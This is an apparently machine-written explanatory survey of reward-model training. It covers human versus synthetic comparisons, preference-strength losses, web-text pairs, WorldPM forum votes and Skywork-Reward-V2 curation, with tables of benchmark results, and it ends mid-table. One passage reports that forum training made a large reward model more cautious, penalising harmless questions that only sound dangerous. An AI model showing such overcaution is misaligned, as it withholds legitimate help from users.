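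Most experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and up to 155,577 human votes from Arena, a chatbot comparison site. One target set had 6,796 science, math and coding comparisons, labeled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers, and another 6,796 were held out for testing. Ordinary training on all the Arena votes gave a test loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 for guessing. Training with learned weights on the votes lowered the loss to 0.557. Part of this improvement could come from less overconfident scores.

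The developer could also train on the target comparisons. Driss and colleagues tested this with a base of 33,000 Arena votes and sets of science, math and coding comparisons of several sizes. For every set size, the best result came from reserving 250 comparisons for choosing the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

Finding weights for the comparisons need not take more compute for a larger reward model. Weights learned with the 0.5B model also lowered the loss of 1.5B, 3B and 7B models on a mixture of 45,000 Arena votes and 5,000 specialized comparisons. A simple rule learned on the smaller dataset, which predicts a comparison's weight from its text, still helped when applied to all 155,577 votes.

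Driss and colleagues also compared human labels with synthetic ones. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the Arena pairs, and it agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. With equal weights, training on 45,000 human comparisons gave a lower test loss than training on 110,000 synthetic ones, and combining the two did not improve on the human data alone. With learned weights, the combination did best.

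This is recent evidence that a human comparison can be worth more than two synthetic ones. But the experiment tests only one mixture of sizes, so it does not measure how much each additional human comparison helps. Human labels may also have had an advantage if the test labels came from Arena users, as the labels in the paper's expert test set did.

### Using the strength of preferences

For Llama 2, Meta's researchers made use of the annotators' strength ratings by subtracting a margin m from the score gap in the loss:

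−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m).

The margin was larger for clearer preferences. With m = 1, a score gap of 1 has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. The researchers found that the margin improved the helpfulness model, especially on clear pairs, but they had to decide how many points each rating was worth.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, require only an ordering of comparisons from stronger to weaker preferences. They put comparisons into small groups and sort each group by a signal of strength, such as agreement between annotators. For two comparisons with score gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first preference is stronger, the model's probability for the observed ordering is

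[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which makes the model learn positive gaps for preferred responses. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If a reward model gives gaps of 2 and 0.5 for two comparisons, the loss is 0.78 when the larger gap belongs to the stronger preference and 1.93 when it belongs to the weaker one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases.

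Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and four annotations for each comparison. They used agreement among the four annotators as the signal and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. The method scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, than ordinary training on the same comparisons. It matched ordinary training's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

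That saving is equivalent to about half a doubling of the data, measured in pairs. But each pair needed four judgments, and the same number of judgments could have labeled four times as many pairs once each. That would be two doublings, although with noisier labels. The method therefore looks most useful for datasets that already have several annotations per pair.

Cheaper signals were less successful. Sorting each annotator's comparisons by response time performed poorly, even though faster responses often indicate stronger preferences. Annotators in MultiPref also had to write justifications and rate separate qualities, which may have obscured the connection between response time and preference strength. Sorting by the preference strength that annotators reported improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

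### Comparisons made from raw web text

Another approach uses no annotators. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut web pages about mathematics into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. They treat the true continuation as the preferred response and the continuations of other passages in the same training batch as rejected ones. They train the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty that keeps scores close to zero.

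All experiments used 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages. A batch of B passages gives B(B − 1) comparisons, so larger batches produce more comparisons from the same text. The table shows the improvement on RewardBench 2 for a reward model initialized from Llama 3.2 3B. Its comparison counts are estimates for one pass over the text.

| Batch size | Comparisons | Math | Safety | Other categories | Overall |
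|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50,000 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 16 | 107,000 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| 32 | 222,000 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |

Increasing the batch size from 16 to 32 doubled the number of comparisons and helped mainly in math, the subject of the training text. Gains elsewhere had mostly leveled off. The batch size also changes the number of training steps, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they are peak gains during training, and the peaks in different columns can come from different points in training.

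When the researchers split passages only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to easier comparisons. Their procedure for keeping sentences whole discarded much of the text, so the rejected continuations tended to come from unrelated pages and were easy to recognize.

An overall gain of 7.7 points still leaves a weak reward model. The 3B Llama models averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2 before training, and the trained one reached 36.2%. With the same recipe, a 3B Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 46.2%, and a 7B version reached 57.0%. The Qwen2.5 models also scored higher before the web training, so their final scores partly reflect earlier training.

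Fan and colleagues then used the 7B reward model to train a 3B Llama policy with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on a set of competition math problems from 26.8% to 42.0%. Training with two reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human checks with language-model judging to curate millions of pairs, gave 41.9% and 43.9%. But using the same Qwen model with a random scalar head and no preference training as the reward model gave 39.9%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the web comparisons, and the close result against Skywork is weak evidence of how well they replace curated ones.

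Label-free training can also reach a plateau. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for text and images that learns by comparing originals with deliberately altered versions. Its benchmark accuracy leveled off under every training change the researchers tried. Only supervision from automatic checks on the policy's own outputs improved its performance in use. Because the researchers trained only a linear head on a frozen model, the plateau may partly reflect how little the reward model could change.

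### What another comparison costs

Fan and colleagues use OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-4o to estimate the cost of synthetic comparisons for ten public datasets. Generating the two responses would cost $0.0012 to $0.0075 per pair, depending mainly on their length, and having GPT-4o judge them would add $0.0009 to $0.0038. All ten datasets, about 849,000 comparisons, would cost roughly $5,700, or two-thirds of a cent per comparison.

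Published prices for human comparisons are hard to find, but labeling time allows a rough estimate. At a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour, a comparison that takes one minute costs $0.25 in wages, and one that takes ten minutes, as in WebGPT, costs $2.50. Doubling a dataset from one million comparisons to two million would then cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million with human labelers, and about $6,700 with a language model. If the early rates of improvement still applied, the added comparisons would raise held-out accuracy by one or two points in either case.

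Synthetic comparisons are so much cheaper than human ones that they could be the better purchase even if each were only a small fraction as useful, provided that additional ones keep adding information. Random errors by many labelers tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but if a judge model consistently favors longer answers, its labels share that bias, and adding more of them will not remove it.

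## WorldPM: fifteen million forum votes and three kinds of test

Researchers can turn votes on millions of public forum answers into human-labeled comparisons without paying anyone. Askell and colleagues used such votes for preference model pretraining, an extra stage before training on ordinary comparisons. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, expanded this stage to about 15 million pairs, five times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. The extra votes made reward models of every size better at spotting flawed responses. On questions with a checkable answer, they consistently helped only the largest model, and they did little to make the models agree more with the overall preferences of human or AI judges.

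### From votes to comparisons

The pairs come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. Wang and colleagues scored each answer by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes and adding a point if the asker had accepted it. They paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. In one pair from the mathematics site, the preferred answer (16 votes) gives a counterexample to a claim about continuous functions, and the other (6 votes) explains when the claim does hold. Both are useful, so the votes reflect more than correctness.

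The size of the vote gap made little overall difference. A reward model trained on pairs one or two votes apart scored 5.3 points lower on RewardBench than one trained on pairs at least eleven votes apart, but 4.1 points higher on RM-Bench.

The reward models started from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. All three were trained for a single pass over the pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same learning rate and batches of about 10,000 pairs. In a preliminary experiment with the 7B model, larger batches gave better results when every run lasted 256 steps. But the runs with the largest batches used 16 times as much data as those with the smallest, so the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than the batch size.

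### Adversarial, objective and subjective tests

Wang and colleagues sorted twelve test sets into adversarial, objective and subjective groups. None of the test sets comes from a forum, so every test measures out-of-distribution transfer.

An adversarial test pairs a sound response with one that looks just as good but has a hidden flaw. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) planted factual errors in good answers. For example, one response correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the altered version is identical except for the word "entanglement" in place of "superposition". An 8B reward model scored the two 4.48 and 4.47.

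In other adversarial items, the rejected response is a well-written answer to the wrong question. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) built one group of items by finding, for each instruction, a similar one that asked for something different. A weaker model answered the original instruction and a stronger model answered the similar one, so the rejected response tends to be more polished. The third adversarial set, from *OffsetBias* (2024), also contains high-quality responses that are off-topic or wrong.

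An objective test has answers that a program or an answer key can check. A typical item pairs two solutions to a competition math problem, only one of which reaches the right result. The six objective sets cover math, coding, expert knowledge and following instructions such as a word limit. Four come from PPE, a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues built to predict how well a reward model will work in training (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). PPE's correctness half has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

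Style can hint at which response is correct even when correctness can be checked. In the coding set MBPP-Plus, the correct responses from Claude 3 Haiku, one of the four models that supplied answers, were mostly the shorter ones. A reward model could do well on those pairs just by preferring shorter responses, so Wang and colleagues removed those pairs.

In a subjective test, the label is someone's choice. One such test is the other half of PPE, which has 16,038 pairs labeled by the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena. In HelpSteer2, trained annotators labeled the responses using written guidelines. For the helpfulness part of a benchmark called RMB, GPT-4 did most of the labeling and people checked the results.

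These categories depend on where the label comes from, so a subjective test can include questions with a right answer. In one Arena item, a user asks for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter preferred a response that claimed to prove it. WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and a correct disproof 0.76. Because the test uses the voter's choice as the label, this counts as a mistake, with a loss of 2.67, almost four times the loss for guessing.

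### Why StackExchange beat Reddit and Quora

Before the full run, Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. StackExchange gave the highest accuracy on all five measures, beating the next best forum by 2.6 to 11.6 percentage points. The table shows accuracy in percent, including results after the filtering described below.

| Training pairs | Arena votes | PPE objective sets | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
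|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, math only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

The quality of the votes explains StackExchange's advantage better than its broad range of topics does, since pairs from the mathematics site alone worked about as well as pairs from the whole network. For the filtered rows, the researchers scored each pair with an existing 72B reward model and dropped those where its scores contradicted the votes. Filtering raised Quora's RewardBench accuracy by 16.4 points, to about StackExchange's level, but raised StackExchange's by only 0.5.

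The filter also passes on some of the larger model's judgment, which could explain part of Quora's improvement, but then StackExchange should have improved by a similar amount. Quora's votes were probably less reliable to begin with, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to StackExchange's stricter moderation.

Wang and colleagues decided against filtering the 15 million pairs, partly because of an experiment with StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected. A model trained on narrowly rejected pairs agreed with only 38.1% of Arena votes and scored 20.3% on RewardBench. Reversing its choices would give 61.9% and 79.7%, not far below the scores of models trained on accepted pairs. They conclude that the rejected pairs reflect genuine preferences that conflict with the filter's. But the experiment can't rule out careless votes, since a pair with the better answer marked as worse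 also teaches a reversed preference.

### Trends at three model sizes

Wang and colleagues tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on each test set as training went on.

| Tests | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Objective (6 sets) | No generalization on any set | Fell slightly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, rose on HumanEvalPack and GPQA | Fell on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

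On the adversarial sets, the loss followed a power law at every size. The planted-error set has only 129 items, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and the agreement among the three sets is more convincing than any one curve. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models overrate polished but flawed responses because they have had too little training data. The kind of data also matters. *OffsetBias* raised a Llama 3 8B judge's accuracy on 160 bias tests from 66.3% to 85.0% by adding pairs that target these flaws to its training data.

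They describe the objective results as emergence, meaning that an ability appears only in larger models. This is plausible for hard questions, because a model that can't solve a graduate-level physics problem will struggle to recognize the right solution. But the measure they used can make a gradual improvement look like a threshold. Suppose that a reward model orders a share s of the pairs correctly and always with the same score gap Δ. Its loss is then

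log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + (1 − s)Δ.

If training widens the score gap from 0.5 to 1 without changing the order of any pair, the loss rises from 0.70 to 0.76 for a model with 55% accuracy and falls from 0.60 to 0.56 for one with 75%. The same change raises the loss of any model with accuracy below about 68% and lowers it above that. The losses of two models can therefore move in opposite directions while the accuracy of both stays the same.

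The results on code suggest that a model can learn something useful even while its loss rises. The 7B model's loss on HumanEvalPack rose during forum training, but after fine-tuning on each of three datasets of ordinary comparisons, the 7B models with forum training were 2.4 to 3.7 points more accurate on that test than those without it. The test has only 228 items, so each of these gains could be due to chance. On IFEval, where the loss had fallen, forum training changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.3 points.

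This artifact is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The 72B model's loss also fell on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where 72B models reached only 58% to 64% accuracy even after fine-tuning. At that accuracy, the loss can keep falling only if the model orders more pairs correctly or its confidence becomes a better indicator of which pairs it has ordered correctly.

Three model sizes are also too few to show whether the ability appears suddenly, especially with a tenfold gap between the two largest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same 82,000 comparisons. RewardBench reasoning accuracy rose gradually, from 95.6% at 7B to 96.6% at 14B, 97.1% at 32B and 98.4% at 72B. These scores are close to the maximum, though, so the test could miss a sudden improvement on harder questions.

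The safety results, which Wang and colleagues report in an appendix, fit none of the three patterns. On RMB's harmlessness comparisons, more forum data lowered the loss for the 1.5B model, left it level for the 7B model and raised it for the 72B model. The researchers attribute this partly to growing caution. Late in training, the loss rose on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

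### The sudden drop after 12.6 million pairs

The 72B model's training loss dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs, roughly four-fifths of the way through the run. The gradient, which determines how much each step changes the weights, spiked at the same moment and soon settled. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences.

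The drop was observed only once, in a single run. Memorization and a change in learning rate are unlikely explanations, because the model never saw the same pair twice and the learning rate had been constant since the initial warm-up. But a stretch of easier pairs at that point in the data could have lowered the training loss. A second run with the pairs in a different order would show whether the drop depends on the data. The benefits for later fine-tuning did not depend on the drop, because they were already substantial after 5 million pairs.

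### Why the subjective loss did not fall

Wang and colleagues think the forum-trained models score style differently from the judges. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while Arena voters and GPT-4 may still favor long, richly formatted responses. A reward model could therefore improve in other ways and still lose points for choosing the shorter response.

Best-of-n results give this explanation some support. The researchers generated 256 responses to each prompt in two benchmarks, had reward models from different stages of training choose the best, and had a language model judge the results. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value conciseness, performance kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective, the 72B model's performance peaked at 600,000 pairs.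 The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so the judging instructions may not be the only cause of the difference.

But length and formatting can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues fitted a correction for length and formatting to the test labels. With this correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human-labeled sets, but further training still did not help. The loss had also stalled on HelpSteer2, where the correction hardly changed anything. The researchers suspect that forum users and annotators also differ in other tastes, which the study did not measure.

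Label noise explains part of the pattern. If only 70% of the labels favor the better response, the formula above applies to a perfect reward model with s = 0.7. Widening the model's score gap from 0.85 to 2 then raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.73, which is worse than guessing. On error-free labels, the same change lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.13. Growing confidence could therefore raise the subjective loss while lowering the objective loss.

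However, noise does not explain why the models stopped improving. The researchers' correction also removes any uniform overconfidence by rescaling the score gaps to fit the labels, yet the corrected loss still didn't improve with more data. The models also seem to have stalled below the accuracy ceiling. Performance on the subjective sets leveled off at around three million forum pairs. The 7B model agreed with 63.1% of Arena votes after two million pairs, while a 7B model trained instead on 800,000 ordinary comparisons reached 65.5%.

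A mismatch between the domains may also be a cause, since forum users write long technical answers and Arena visitors compare chatbots. If so, the mismatch is probably in what the voters value, which is close to the researchers' own explanation. Subject matter is probably not responsible, because pairs about mathematics alone did just as well on Arena votes as pairs from all of StackExchange. The difference between human and machine writing is not a good explanation either, because the responses in the adversarial and objective tests also come mostly from language models, and the 72B model improved on all of those tests.

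The small number of model sizes matters less here, because each model went through many stages of training and the loss did not fall at any of the three sizes. It still limits any conclusion about how size affects subjective judgment.

Fine-tuning gives the best evidence for a conflict in tastes. Wang and colleagues trained two 72B models on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, after first training one of them on forum votes. That model agreed with 65.5% of Arena votes, compared with 62.2% for the other, a gain several times the standard error if the test used all 16,038 pairs. Forum training had therefore taught the model something useful about subjective quality, and a small set of ordinary comparisons may have been enough to teach it how to weigh what it had learned.

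### Later tests that separate correctness from taste

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests taste more directly, with 1,800 pairs of creative writing in English and Chinese. It excludes responses with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt, as well as pairs with large differences in length. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Three generative models that reason before choosing averaged 67%, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English.

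Label noise probably doesn't explain why the scalar models did so badly. At least two of three trained annotators had to agree on each pair, and no model could reach 81.8% if the labels were mostly noise. The result supports the view that scalar reward models learn to detect errors more readily than they learn taste, although one of the four was designed for math and was unlikely to do well.

The evidence on size is weaker. *Beyond Correctness* reports that a 27B scalar model did no better than an 8B one. But the 27B model's English scores are identical to those of the 7B math model in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average, so one of the two rows probably contains copying errors. In Chinese, the 27B model scored 51.2% and the 8B model 52.0%, a difference well within the noise for 600 pairs. The two models also belong to different families, and neither was trained on anywhere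 near 15 million forum pairs.

Reward models' scores on everyday questions also differ from their scores on tests of correctness. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compares seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. On a new test of subjective daily questions, they scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, and two models 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 were almost level. The paper links this narrow range to human agreement, which it puts at 70% to 80%, so the range may be narrow partly because the highest achievable score is low. Whatever the cause, a large gain on tests of correctness may bring only a small gain on matters of taste.

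### What forum training adds before fine-tuning

Developers would normally train a forum-trained model further on comparisons closer to their own task. Wang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2, with about 100,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, and with about 800,000 from the RLHFlow collection. The table gives accuracy on the OffsetBias test in percent and the gains in points.

| Fine-tuning comparisons | 7B, no forum training | 7B, forum training | Gain | 72B, no forum training | 72B, forum training | Gain |
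|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 78.9 | 86.6 | +7.7 | 83.1 | 89.8 | +6.6 |
| 100,000 | 81.7 | 82.9 | +1.3 | 87.3 | 88.1 | +0.8 |
| 800,000 | 83.4 | 85.7 | +2.3 | 87.9 | 87.5 | −0.4 |

The paper reports gains as percentages of the starting score, so the first gain of 7.7 points appears there as 9.8%. Most of the benefit disappears with 100,000 comparisons, although at 7B the benefit is slightly larger with 800,000 than with 100,000. The three datasets also differ in content and quality, so fine-tuning on subsets of a single dataset would show how much of the decline is due to quantity.

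These scores include the correction for length and formatting, which relies on the test labels. A developer using the raw scores doesn't have this correction. At 7B, forum training improves the raw scores more than the corrected ones, with gains of 18.6, 5.2 and 7.0 points for the three datasets. At 72B, the raw scores rise by 9.5 and 1.4 points for the first two datasets and fall by 1.3 for the third.

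The decline is steadier across the eight objective tests. With the correction, the average gain from forum training at 7B was 2.6 points after fine-tuning on 7,000 ordinary comparisons, 2.1 after 100,000 and 1.6 after 800,000. At 72B, the gains were 5.2, 3.3 and 0.8. The larger model therefore gained more than the smaller one after fine-tuning on 7,000 or 100,000 comparisons, but less after 800,000.

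Forum votes can sometimes replace a large number of ordinary comparisons. On OffsetBias, both model sizes did better with forum training and 7,000 comparisons than with 800,000 comparisons alone. On RM-Bench math, however, the 72B model scored 77.7% with forum training and 7,000 comparisons, and 87.8% with 800,000 comparisons alone. A developer with little preference data would probably gain a lot from forum votes, but would still need other comparisons for math.

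Better benchmark scores do not guarantee a better policy. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the same company, reports that reward model benchmarks failed to predict the results of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained policies with two 72B reward models, one of which started from WorldPM. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based model scored higher on all five of the company's internal tests, by 1.1 points on open-ended questions and 7.9 on code, and 2.1 points higher on Arena Hard. The result is encouraging, but it is a single comparison that relies heavily on private tests.

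Alibaba released the 72B model, and NVIDIA's researchers tried it as a starting point for their own reward model. With their 82,000 comparisons, WorldPM was ahead early in training, but the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct model finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 95.2% to WorldPM's 94.1%. About three-quarters of the difference came from the difficult chat questions, which Wang and colleagues count as adversarial. In their own tests, forum training also lowered the 72B model's accuracy on those questions, by 1.5 points after fine-tuning on 100,000 comparisons. NVIDIA's comparison may understate the value of the votes, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, whereas WorldPM appears to have started from the base version of Qwen2.5.

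## Skywork-Reward-V2 and model size on public leaderboards

In 2025, researchers at Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons that other groups had published, discarded 14 million, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the remaining 26 million. Within this series, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, larger models scored higher on almost every public benchmark. Size predicts scores much less well on leaderboards that mix reward models from many developers. On one major benchmark, it explains about a quarter of the variation in scores, and some small models outscore models ten times as large.

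### How to read the benchmark scores

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The overall score is the average of the scores on four sections: Chat (358 prompts), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). One Chat prompt therefore counts about four times as much as one Reasoning prompt. Early scores also include a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. ArmoRM, the 8B model that led in the 2024 paper, scored 89.0 with that section and would have scored 90.8 without it.

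RM-Bench, the benchmark with planted errors, also uses pairs. On easy pairs the better response has the more elaborate style, on normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the worse response has the more elaborate style. The final score is the average accuracy across the three levels. A reward model that judged only by style would get all of the easy pairs, half of the normal pairs and none of the hard pairs right, so it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

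*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by offering four responses, only one of them right, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Five of the six domains in its 1,865 prompts use this format. They cover factuality, precise instructions (such as avoiding a certain letter), math, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, Ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties by scoring every right answer above every wrong one and keeping the gap between right and wrong larger than the spread among the right answers. For example, if a model scores red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 3.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so it meets both conditions.

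Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they have to pick the right response out of four instead of two. If a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it picks the right response out of four only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve the same right response. The overall score weights the six domains equally, although three have fewer than 200 prompts each, so its standard error is roughly 1.2 points.

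### From 40 million comparisons to 26 million

Skywork took its comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the comparisons, a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both. The researchers cleaned the data in two stages and used human annotators only in the first.

The first stage began with 80,000 comparisons from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each one, language models described the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should do. Annotators then checked the preference label. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed a "gold" set. The researchers then repeated three steps eight times:

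1. They trained a reward model on comparisons that language models had labeled, and tested it on the gold set.
2. They searched the unchecked data for comparisons similar to those the reward model found difficult. If it gave the correct label a probability p above 0.5, they retrieved 8(1 − p) similar comparisons, rounded up. That means one comparison at p = 0.9 and four at p = 0.6. If it chose the wrong response, they retrieved eight.
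3. Several language models labeled the new comparisons by vote, with similar gold comparisons in the prompt as examples. Annotators labeled more comparisons for the gold set.

This stage produced about a million comparisons. Fewer than 20 annotators together labeled 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

In the second stage, the researchers trained another reward model on the human-checked comparisons alone. They kept a comparison from the remaining data if both this model and either the best first-stage reward model or the language models agreed with its original label. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

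### Scores by size

The researchers trained seven models on the 26 million comparisons and an eighth on the same data plus discarded comparisons with their labels reversed. The table shows four of the seven benchmarks they used and the average of all seven. For comparison, it also includes INF-ORM, the best earlier open reward model by that average, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Arena votes | Average of seven |
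|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 66.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
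| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

In the Qwen3 family, the average rose by 2.9 points per doubling in size from 0.6B to 1.7B, by 2.1 from 1.7B to 4B, and by 1.5 from 4B to 8B. The only decline was on JudgeBench, a test of hard questions with checkable answers, where the 4B model scored 3.4 points below the 1.7B model. Agreement with Arena votes rose at every step, so size can help with subjective judgments too. WorldPM's results with forum-trained models had left this unclear.

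The gains varied by skill. On RewardBench 2, the 8B Qwen3 model beat the 0.6B one by 38.9 points on Ties and 21.6 on factuality, but by only 5.4 on math. Ties has 102 prompts and accounts for 38% of the overall difference between the two models.

The starting model mattered about as much as size. Reward models trained on the curated data averaged 75.4 when they started from Qwen2.5 7B, 79.3 from Qwen3 8B, 82.8 from Gemma 2 9B, and 85.8 from Llama 3.1 8B, a range of ten points among models of nearly equal size. Increasing the size of the Qwen3 models thirteenfold added 8.4 points.

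Some of these small models beat much larger ones. The 1.7B model scored higher than the 70B INF-ORM on five of the seven benchmarks and on average. Generative models compared better with Skywork's, particularly on questions with checkable answers. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting, against 80.0 for the Llama 3.1 8B reward model. A panel of the language models that had labeled Skywork's data averaged 86.0 across the seven benchmarks, almost the same as that reward model's 85.8.

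The smallest models look weaker in an internal test of agreement with human judgments. The 1.7B model agreed with people 71.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, even though it scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-4o on the benchmark average. The Llama 3.1 8B model reached 81.2%. Language models helped to label both Skywork's training data and several of the benchmarks, so a reward model may score higher on those benchmarks by learning patterns in the labels that come from the language models.

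### Separating quantity from curation

The researchers used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million comparisons, to test the effect of curation. After each of the eight rounds, they trained reward models on all the comparisons collected so far, treating the labels in different ways. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Data collected | Original labels | Filtered without human labels | Filtered with human labels | Filtered with human labels, rejected pairs reversed |
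|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| After round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

With the original labels, eight rounds of new data added 2.2 points. Adding 12 million more uncurated comparisons in the second stage left the model no better than the one trained on the seed data. Similarly, extra data did not reliably raise RewardBench scores in the four-dataset experiments of Shen and colleagues. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the model trained on the filtered set after round 8 scored 6.8 points higher than the one trained on the unfiltered set, even though the filtered set contained fewer comparisons.

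Filtering may have helped so much because many errors in public datasets come from a few judge models with the same biases. A reward model can learn those biases as if they were preferences, so these errors can do more harm than the random label flips that Shen and colleagues tested.

The filtered columns are weaker evidence about the effect of data quantity. Each round added comparisons, but it also improved the reward model used for filtering, enlarged the gold set and concentrated on the current model's mistakes. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. Training on random fractions of the final dataset would isolate the effect of quantity. The closest result to this comes from partway through a single training run, when an 8B model had trained on 290,000 curated comparisons, or 1.8% of the 16 million, and had already outscored the best earlier 70B model.

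Human annotation was important, but it depended on tools. In a separate experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. In another, annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure. The same annotators labeled a different sample under each condition. Reward models trained on these samples before annotation scored up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation could be noise.

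### Parameter count and leaderboard rank

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also lists scores for 24 scalar reward models from earlier work. These models date from 2025 or earlier and have 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. There seems to be no published analysis of how size relates to score across them, so the table below is a new calculation from the listed scores. It gives the mean and range for each size group, and its last two rows come from a straight-line fit of score against the logarithm of parameter count.

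| Size | Models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | 2 | 85.3 (82.0 to 88.5) | 49.4 (39.0 to 59.7) | 66.2 (both) |
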